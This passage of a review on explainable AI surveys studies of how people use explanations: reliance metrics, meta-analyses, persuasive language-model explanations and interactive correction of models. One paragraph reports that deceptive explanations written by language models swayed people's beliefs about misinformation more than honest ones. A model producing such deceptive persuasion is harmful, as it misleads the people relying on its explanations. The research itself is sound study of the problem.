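- **Control:** people use a leading system that cannot explain itself.

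The control condition matters because a developer may have to change a model to make it explainable. Suppose loan officers make the right decision in 76% of cases with the control system, 73% with the explainable system when it gives no explanations, and 77% when it gives them. The explanations raise accuracy by four percentage points, but changing the model lowers it by three, so the lender gains only one point by switching to the new system. A study without the control would overestimate that gain.

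Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that the organisers had intended to test all the teams on common problems but decided they would learn more from a wide range of tasks. This made it harder to compare one team's explanations with another's, and evaluators had to judge many different experiments. Eric Vorm's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring the design of each study. It covered the task and its setting, the explanations and how the system presented them, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and the collection and analysis of data. A well-designed study could score highly even if it showed that an explanation didn't work.

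About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the experiments on their own, many on crowdsourcing websites. Unsupervised studies can recruit far more people, but no researcher is there to notice when a participant has misunderstood the task.

DARPA had also hoped for a computational model of how people respond to explanations, which might have reduced the need for such experiments. The psychology team could not produce one. It instead developed descriptive models, which helped researchers decide what to measure but could not predict the results.

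### Testing understanding by prediction

One of the quickest ways to test people's mental model of a system is to ask them to predict what it will do. For an AI agent that learns by trial and error, researchers have usually asked people to predict its next move. But such an agent learns to maximise its reward over time, so someone could predict a move without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether people could identify the agent's goal.

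Researchers trained four agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and then ghosts, and one to survive. The fourth learned to lose a life as fast as possible. The researchers then showed 100 people moments from the game, with an explanation of the agent's decision. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

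| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

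People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they did only slightly better than chance when using the sentence. When they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right just 21% of the time. With the heatmap, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. People may have assumed that an agent looks at the same things as a human player with the same goal.

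The results for each goal also show how people got their answers. About half the time, people who saw the chart of expected rewards correctly identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but they were close to chance on the other agents. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign without understanding how it played.

The video may have done best because it showed what the agent tended to do, which helps people infer its goal. The sentence and the heatmap describe only the next move, so they could fail this test and still be useful for other purposes. A developer might still use the heatmap to find out that an agent is ignoring ghosts. Some participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them, and the study did not check whether people were paying attention during the questions. Clearer instructions might have raised the scores,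 but the gap between how well people understood and how well they thought they understood would still be a problem for anyone relying on ratings.

### When empty explanations satisfy people

Another way to test satisfaction ratings is to give some people an explanation that contains no useful information. Psychologists call such explanations "placebic", after the placebos in drug trials. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations with no explanation and with "actionable" explanations, which contained information that people could use.

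The task was to choose when people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, and the best age for a married person can depend on the spouse's pension. The researchers divided 189 online participants equally into three groups. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answers. One group also received empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would bring a person the most benefits in the long run. Another received actionable ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations.

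In the test, people who had received actionable explanations chose ages that were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The difference between actionable and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between actionable explanations and none was not. The actionable group also earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers than both other groups. This is good evidence that actionable explanations work better than empty ones, and weaker evidence that they work better than having only the right answers to learn from.

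Yet the two groups that received explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. A developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the explanations that worked.

People who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice session and to think that the explanations had helped them more. Shymanski and colleagues found that these ratings were more closely related to how well people did than to which kind of explanation they had received. A loan officer who has done well, for example, may rate an explanation highly even if it didn't help.

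The explanations in this experiment taught people how to do a task, rather than helping them decide when to follow an AI system. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and few participants knew much about the subject. Experts might recognise an empty explanation more easily. Chromik and colleagues had earlier found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test of it, which Shymanski and colleagues mention as a possible remedy. Researchers who want ratings could therefore collect them after a test.

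### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

A loan officer can understand a model and still follow it at the wrong times. To measure this, researchers need to know what she would have decided alone. If she and the model both want to refuse an applicant, her refusal doesn't show whether she relied on the model or on herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They counted only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differed and one of them was right, and defined two rates:

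relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a correct answer ÷ all cases where only the person was right

Each rate runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgement would score 1 on both. Suppose loan officers assess 100 old loans whose outcomes the lender knows. Working alone, the officers assess 70 correctly and the AI assesses 80 correctly.

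| First decision and AI advice | Cases | Correct in the end, without explanations | Correct in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **78** | **79** |

The explanations raise accuracy by one case, but they also make the officers worse at telling good advice from bad. Relative AI reliance, the share of cases where the officers switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, rises from 70% to 85%. Relative self-reliance falls from 40% to 20%, so the officers keep half as many of their correct decisions when the AI is wrong. They now switch to the AI's answer in 80% of those cases, up from 60%. Most of the change comes from following the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

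The AI alone gets 80 decisions right, so the lender could do better by removing the officers. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard than the two rates, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. The officers don't meet this standard with or without explanations, although they would have made 90 correct decisions if they had always known when to follow the AI.

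The value of the extra correct decision also depends on what the mistakes cost. The explanations prevent three mistakes and cause two. If the three prevented mistakes are refusals of reliable borrowers and the two new ones are loans that default, the lender could easily lose money.

The result would also change with the mix of cases. Suppose that only the AI was right in 10 cases and only the officers in 20. At the same two rates, the officers would get 75 right without explanations and an average of 72.5 with them. So an experiment with unusually many AI mistakes can make an explanation look harmful even if it would help slightly in ordinary use, and the reverse is also possible.

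Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was normally right 86% of the time. They selected reviews so that the AI was right about only half of them, which gave them enough mistakes to study. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed. Average trust ratings were almost identical with and without the highlighting, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect.

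Other experiments have produced patterns closer to the invented one. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but finds no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

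The two-step procedure could underestimate how readily real loan officers would follow the model. An officer at work may see the score before forming an opinion, and people who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

### Why studies are hard to compare

Researchers do not agree on how to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten used the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Another ten used an older approach that counts every case, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The other two measured how far the AI dominated people's decisions, for better or worse.

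The choice of measure can change the result considerably. In the invented example without explanations, the AI is right in 80 cases and the officers end up with its answer in 74 of them. By the older measure, they follow correct advice 92.5% of the time. Their relative AI reliance is only 70%, because it leaves out the 60 cases in which they needed no help. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared the first from one study with the second from another would draw a false conclusion about which group relied on AI better.

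Measures of trust also vary. Some researchers use an established scale for trust in automation, others write their own questions, and many ask about confidence or usefulness instead. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ratings can still predict how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to trust and believe the AI agreed with it more, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Agreement alone does not show appropriate reliance either, because someone who agrees with everything an AI recommends will also accept its mistakes.

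### Who takes part, and in what

Most papers on explainable AI contain no test with people. Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. They looked for papers whose wording suggested that people had taken part, so they may have missed some. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, more than nine in ten papers would offer no direct evidence that anyone understood the explanations. Many papers don't need such a study, for instance if they only make an existing method faster.

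When researchers do test explanations with people, they seldom choose people who would use them. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Almost half of the studies used tasks that did not match the participants' expertise. A crowd worker playing a loan officer has no experience to check an explanation against, and loses at most a small bonus if the borrower defaults. The worker might follow bad advice that a loan officer would recognise, or ignore good advice because checking it isn't worth the effort.

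Seven of the studies used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Simulation lets researchers control when the AI is wrong, but the mistakes they invent may be easier or harder to notice than those of a real model. Raees and Papangelis included only peer-reviewed studies that measured behaviour, so they left out research that relied on questionnaires alone.

Proxy tasks stand in for the real one, such as having people predict a model's output, which is much easier than following the results of their decisions for a year. But Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Shymanski and colleagues, argued that neither prediction tests nor satisfaction ratings reliably show how well people will decide with an AI's help. For example, an officer may be able to predict that the model will refuse an applicant and still not know whether to overrule it.

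Small samples are less common than critics sometimes suggest. The studies in the 2026 review averaged about 309 participants, although the numbers varied widely. Studies with experts are often much smaller, such as the hospital project in which nine clinicians supplied the questions. Even a large study can have little data on the cases that matter most. In the invented example, relative self-reliance depends on only 10 of the 100 loans, so its fall from 40% to 20% is a difference of two decisions. Researchers would need many more loans or officers to rule out chance.

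Most studies also measure a single session. A loan officer who uses a model for months will discover some of its mistakes when loans go unpaid, and may stop reading the explanations. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time.

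## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

In the invented test on 100 old loans, loan officers got 70 right on their own, 78 with the AI's advice, and 79 when an explanation came with the advice. The lender could truthfully say that officers with explained advice got nine more loans right than officers working alone, although the advice without an explanation accounted for eight of those nine.

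Some studies compare people who receive AI advice with explanations to people who work alone. This measures the effect of the whole system, which is easily confused with the effect of the explanations. Isolating the latter requires a comparison with people who receive the same advice without explanations, and on average explanations add very little. They often make people follow AI advice more, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The exceptions give some idea of what a useful explanation has to do.

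### Early experiments

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between two options with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations brought no specific improvement.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) identified a problem with earlier studies that had concluded that explanations improve decisions. In the studies they list, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised and would have done better without them, so an explanation could look helpful just by persuading people to agree with it. They therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which gave each a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

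The study recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, though many failed the screening. In two tasks, workers decided whether a beer or book review was positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and workers earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

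People judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. In all three tasks, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations never significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence score. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

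With book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone could judge those reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

To improve the explanations, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand for some workers, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. The team also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed its uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly because they still had to work out which uncertain answers were wrong.

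### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The figures below are standardised differences, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically vary. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means five percentage points.

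Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined results from only nine articles. Haag's later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), included 27. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked more broadly at people working with AI, with or without explanations, using 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and extract the numbers from them.

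| Meta-analysis | People with AI against people alone | Explained against unexplained advice | People with AI against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | +0.59 (explained advice only) | +0.07, not significant | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | +0.64 | No significant effect of explanations | −0.23 |
| Haag, 2026 | +0.52 (explained advice only) | +0.09 | – |
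| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | +0.53 | Not compared directly | −0.35 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. Haag's 0.09 would be less than one percentage point for the loan officers. It is statistically significant, but even this small figure may be too high. The difference was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so switching from one to another is unlikely to be a general solution.

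Individual effects can be large in both directions even when their average is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that a new study could plausibly find anything from a substantial loss (−0.59) to a substantial gain (+0.74) from adding explanations. The two meta-analyses also differed in what they counted as an explanation. The 2022 analysis counted a display of the AI's confidence, while Haag's comparison group included some people who saw a confidence score but no other explanation.

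The 2026 results for generative AI seem more favourable, since experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments in which it didn't. But the experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or more suitable tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

As the last column shows, people often make a good AI's decisions worse. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that this depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They describe an earlier experiment that used the same design for three tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone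 and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation within a single decision. In the study, 27 people worked on puzzles in which one piece of a visual pattern was missing. They chose an answer, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or text written by a language model.

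| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but they became more confident only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. A loan officer who became more confident in this way might be less willing to ask a colleague for a second opinion. People who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again, but a second experiment avoided this by showing each of 100 people at most one kind of support. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while those with AI support solved 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant difference between the kinds of support.

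More persuasive explanations might do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people, who judged either whether somebody earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Three groups also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

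Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction or the neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive style, though this difference could be due to chance.

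Plain, reasonable prose was therefore enough to increase reliance. The participants were laypeople who each judged 20 cases. Newer models may write differently from GPT-4o. Marusich and colleagues compared its texts with those of more recent models and did not expect substantially different results, but they did not test the newer texts on people.

Experience doesn't necessarily protect people either. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. All participants first completed a short training module. The AI was right 80% of the time.

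| | No AI | AI's answer | Answer and text explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors: correct overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| Others: correct overall | 71.4% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Tutors: wrong when the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Others: wrong when the AI was wrong | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Tutors: wrong when the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Others: wrong when the AI was right | 22.3% | 13.4% | 11.5% |

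Text explanations made people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes and less likely to reject its correct answers. The two effects largely cancelled out, and neither text nor highlighting significantly changed accuracy. People also took longer. Tutors spent about 10 seconds on each case with the text, compared with 6 seconds when they saw only the AI's answer.

The tutors resisted wrong advice more often than the others did, but they also rejected more correct advice. Since the AI was usually right, their scepticism caused more mistakes than it prevented. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because the tutors were no better than the others without the AI, and averaged only 22 years old. The first column also shows that even without seeing the AI's answer, people got more than half of the cases the AI got wrong wrong themselves. Chen and colleagues count every such mistake as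 overreliance when people could see the AI's wrong answer, although people would have made many of them anyway. An explanation can do little to help people catch an AI's errors in cases that people also find difficult.

### Why explanations often fail to help

One possibility is that people don't read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this partly by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, see the AI's suggestion, and then make a final choice. In one version, the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation to pick the wrong answer as proof of paying attention. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

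That figure exaggerates the problem, because the hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, so people had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about twice as long on the AI's suggestion when it contradicted them, but they still spent less than five seconds on it in 44.8% of cases.

The form of the explanation also mattered, although every form contained the same kind of information. When the AI disagreed with people, the odds that they switched to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a paragraph of text as with no explanation. Highlighting the important data had no clear effect. People with no experience of AI who read the text switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73.3% of the cases where they had been right. They seem to have responded more to being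 given an argument than to how good it was. People with AI experience were better at judging when to switch, doing so in 51.1% of the cases where the AI was right and 36.9% of the cases where they had been right. These results are exploratory, because the researchers had designed the experiment for another purpose.

If inattention is the problem, designers could make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called this "cognitive forcing" in *To Trust or to Think*. They had people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. According to Spillner and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation, but people liked them less. A lender that chose its interface based on its officers' preferences would probably reject these designs.

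Forcing people to think can also have a drawback. In Spillner and colleagues' study, where everyone had to decide first, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. They followed the AI in only 48% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. Careful reading did not seem to be enough either, since people who spent longer on the AI's suggestion did no better. Final accuracy was 75.1% when people took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20, probably because they hesitated over harder cases.

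Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation is almost as much work as doing the task, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer or to ignore the explanation. They tested this with mazes, varying how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much people earned for a correct answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. On this account, a loan officer with 60 applications to finish by five o'clock is making a reasonable choice, not being careless, when she skips the table of contributions, because her employer has given her little time to check and no reward for doing it.

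*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the deeper problem is the content of most explanations. An explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. Most explanations instead show why the model chose its answer. The loan officer can confirm that a debt ratio of 45% lowered the applicant's score by 0.9, but she can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay.

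This account explains why effort and attention often don't lead to better decisions. A loan officer could study a feature attribution at length and still be unable to tell whether the prediction was right. The account also suggests that linking the missed payment in the explanation to the bank's record would help her, because she could check whether the payment was really late. That would verify one input, but not the prediction. Few consequential decisions allow more checking than this, because the outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults next year, isn't known when the decision is made.

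### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023), whose review of how people explain things helped to shape the field, proposed a more radical change. He argued that a recommendation draws people's attention to one answer, which the explanation then justifies. His alternative, "evaluative AI", makes no recommendation by default. The person considers several hypotheses, and the system gives evidence for and against each one.

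An applicant has an income of 60,000, a debt ratio of 45% and no missed payments. The lender's model gives a score of 0.4 and recommends approval. Under Miller's proposal, the loan officer would see, instead of the score, that the income counts towards repayment (+0.8) and the debt ratio towards default (−0.9). She could add what she knew about the applicant's job before deciding. She could also tell from the nearly equal weights that the case was close, which a recommendation to approve would not show her.

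Tests of the idea have given conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that giving people evidence for and against each hypothesis led to more accurate decisions and less overreliance than giving them a recommendation, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who used an evaluative system were no more accurate than people with no AI or with other kinds of AI support, and they took significantly longer than people who worked alone or received only recommendations.

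In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one group saw highlighted evidence for both answers. This did not improve accuracy, but the AI still recommended one of the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about Miller's idea. The proposal also has a limitation that better design cannot remove, because the same model supplies the evidence on both sides. If it has no data on the applicant's new job, that job will not appear on either side. The 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI suggests that an officer who is worse than the model at weighing evidence may do worse without its recommendation.

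### When explanations mislead

People who build models can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular explanation tools, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much and used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart to mean that the model was ready to use. This is serious because organisations often count on their data scientists to catch problems that end users would miss.

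Nobody meant to deceive these data scientists. In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Riedl use "pitfalls" to mean unintended harms caused by explanations, as opposed to "dark patterns", which are designed to trick people. One of their examples is the robot that displayed unlabelled numbers, which many people took as a sign of intelligence even though the designers hadn't meant them to impress anyone.

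The loan officer may react the same way to a pitfall and to a trick. Suppose the lender's software shows every contribution to three decimal places, and she assumes that the model is very precise. That would be a pitfall if a programmer had just left the default setting, but a dark pattern if a manager had chosen the format so that officers would stop overruling the scores. A designer with good intentions can find pitfalls by testing explanations with users and watching for misplaced trust. A manager who wants compliance could run the same tests and keep the version that misleads people most, so protection against dark patterns has to come from outside, for example from an auditor.

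Language models make deliberate deception easy, since they can write a fluent case for any answer. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Marusich and colleagues' own persuasive texts were honest in a limited sense, because each one argued for the prediction the model had made. Those texts still increased agreement with wrong predictions, so a rule against arguing for answers the AI did not give would leave much of the problem unsolved.

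### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments have found clear benefits, and several of these gave people something they could check. In Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, 80 people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that got 60% of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, more than the AI alone.

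With these explanations, people followed correct advice more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and also corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5% compared with 27.5%), so they were not simply agreeing more. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. This may explain why the explanations helped here when the same kind did not help with the visual puzzles. But it cannot be the only reason, because expert-written explanations of the same questions raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Those explanations, from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, were at most two sentences long, so they may have given readers less to check. The experiment had only 20 people in each group and needs repeating.

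*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations helped people do their own jobs, in experiments on inspecting products for defects and finding lung lesions in X-rays. Radiologists given AI advice with explanations were significantly more precise than those given the advice alone, meaning that a larger share of the lesions they reported were real. The researchers examined precision because radiologists tend to be cautious, since missing a lesion is worse than reporting one that isn't there. A radiologist who sees which part of an image influenced the AI can use her training to judge that part, whereas a layperson would learn much less from it.

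These cases fit the finding that people add most when they are good at the task themselves, and they fit the book reviews, where people could recognise the AI's mistakes. None of these conditions guarantees a benefit. Raees and Papangelis looked at attempts to improve appropriate reliance through explanations and other methods, and counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect.

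Telling people when the AI is likely to be wrong may also help them more than telling them why it gave an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 110 people made decisions with the help of AI systems whose confidence scores varied in quality. When an AI was right 66% of the time and its confidence scores didn't indicate when it was wrong, people's final accuracy was 67%. When the advice was equally accurate but the confidence scores almost perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, people's accuracy was 78%. They also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had equally informative confidence scores. Real systems' confidence scores are rarely this informative. Even so, before adding explanations, a lender should find out whether they help its loan officers more than a reliable confidence score would.

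## How can explanations let users steer what a model learns?

A loan officer who notices a bad reason in a model's explanation can overrule the score for that applicant, but the model will apply the same reason to the next one unless someone changes what it has learned. In explanatory interactive learning, people correct a model's explanations, and a program retrains the model to fit the corrections.

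### Gunning's question

David Gunning's plan for DARPA's research programme included correction from the start, but as an optional extra. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) listed six questions that users have about an AI system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and "How do I correct an error?" In Gunning's picture of a user with an explainable system, the last question became "I know why you erred", but a user can know why a system erred without being able to fix the error. He wanted explanations to cover individual decisions, overall strengths and weaknesses, future behaviour and, "(perhaps)", how to correct the system's mistakes. His evaluation plan gave "extra credit" for correction.

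The programme mainly aimed to help end users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. Gunning expected each development team to combine machine-learning researchers with specialists in human–computer interaction, and to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. The teams worked on helping analysts find items of interest in large data collections and helping operators direct autonomous systems such as drones. The teams could alter neural networks to learn features that people recognise, build models that people can read directly, or infer a readable approximation of an opaque model.

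Gunning and Aha summarised the eleven systems under development, two of which clearly let users change the model. The Palo Alto Research Center's system controlled a simulated drone and had a module for test pilots to refine and train it. The University of Texas at Dallas was building a system to recognise activities in video, such as the steps of cooking a meal. Its users could correct the model and add background knowledge. The summary describes designs and early demonstrations, so it doesn't show how well the corrections worked.

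In a short article, *XAI*, Gunning, Stefik and four colleagues (2019) listed as an open issue how users could "interact with explanations to provide feedback and steer learning". One of the six, Simone Stumpf, had already worked on EluciDebug, an email sorter that let people adjust the words it relied on. In the programme's 2021 retrospective, Gunning and his co-authors wrote that they expected systems that can both produce and consume explanations to be key to closer collaboration between people and AI, partly because of a Berkeley study of AI systems that take advice.

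Some fields have barely started using explanations to let users steer what a model learns. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) still lists learning from users' corrections of explanations as future work for recommender systems that use several kinds of data, such as text and images.

### Why a label is weaker feedback than a reason

People usually teach a classifier with labels, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Suppose the invented lender adds a postcode rating to its model. The rating has a weight of 0.5 and runs from 0, for districts where few past borrowers repaid, to 1, for districts where nearly all did. A past borrower had an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 30% and no missed payments, and lived in a district rated 1. She scored 1.0, so the model correctly predicted that she would repay. Without the rating she would have scored 0.5, and the prediction would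 still have been correct.

Her label therefore fits a model that uses postcodes just as well as one that doesn't. If anything, training on it would slightly increase the weight on postcode. But a loan officer who sees the explanation can object that her neighbours' debts are no evidence of her own. This objection distinguishes the two models because it applies only to the one that uses postcodes.

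*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a more dangerous case, first reported by Caruana and colleagues. A model trained on pneumonia patients' records learned that asthma lowered the risk of hospital readmission. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care. Every label was accurate, and more records from the same hospitals would have repeated the pattern.

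Ross and colleagues isolated the problem with small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three pixels at the top middle all differed from each other. In the other class, neither was true. The labels therefore gave no indication of which rule mattered, and the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This required marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

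Reasons can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. When the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 with labels alone. But marking the corners as irrelevant made it less accurate when there were few images, perhaps because the other rule is harder to learn.

### Turning a correction into training data

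Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method called CAIPI that works with any classifier. The name is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the method uses LIME to explain predictions. It repeats six steps:

1. The program chooses a case, usually one whose label would be especially informative.
2. The model predicts the label.
3. LIME estimates which inputs contributed most to the prediction.
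4. A person checks the prediction and the explanation, and corrects them if necessary.
5. The program turns any correction of the explanation into new training examples, called counterexamples.
6. The program retrains the model on the old and new examples together.

What the person does in step 4 depends on whether the prediction and the explanation are right. If both are right, the person corrects nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label and can ignore the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the inputs that should not have counted. Ordinary interactive learning cannot handle this last case, because the label is already correct.

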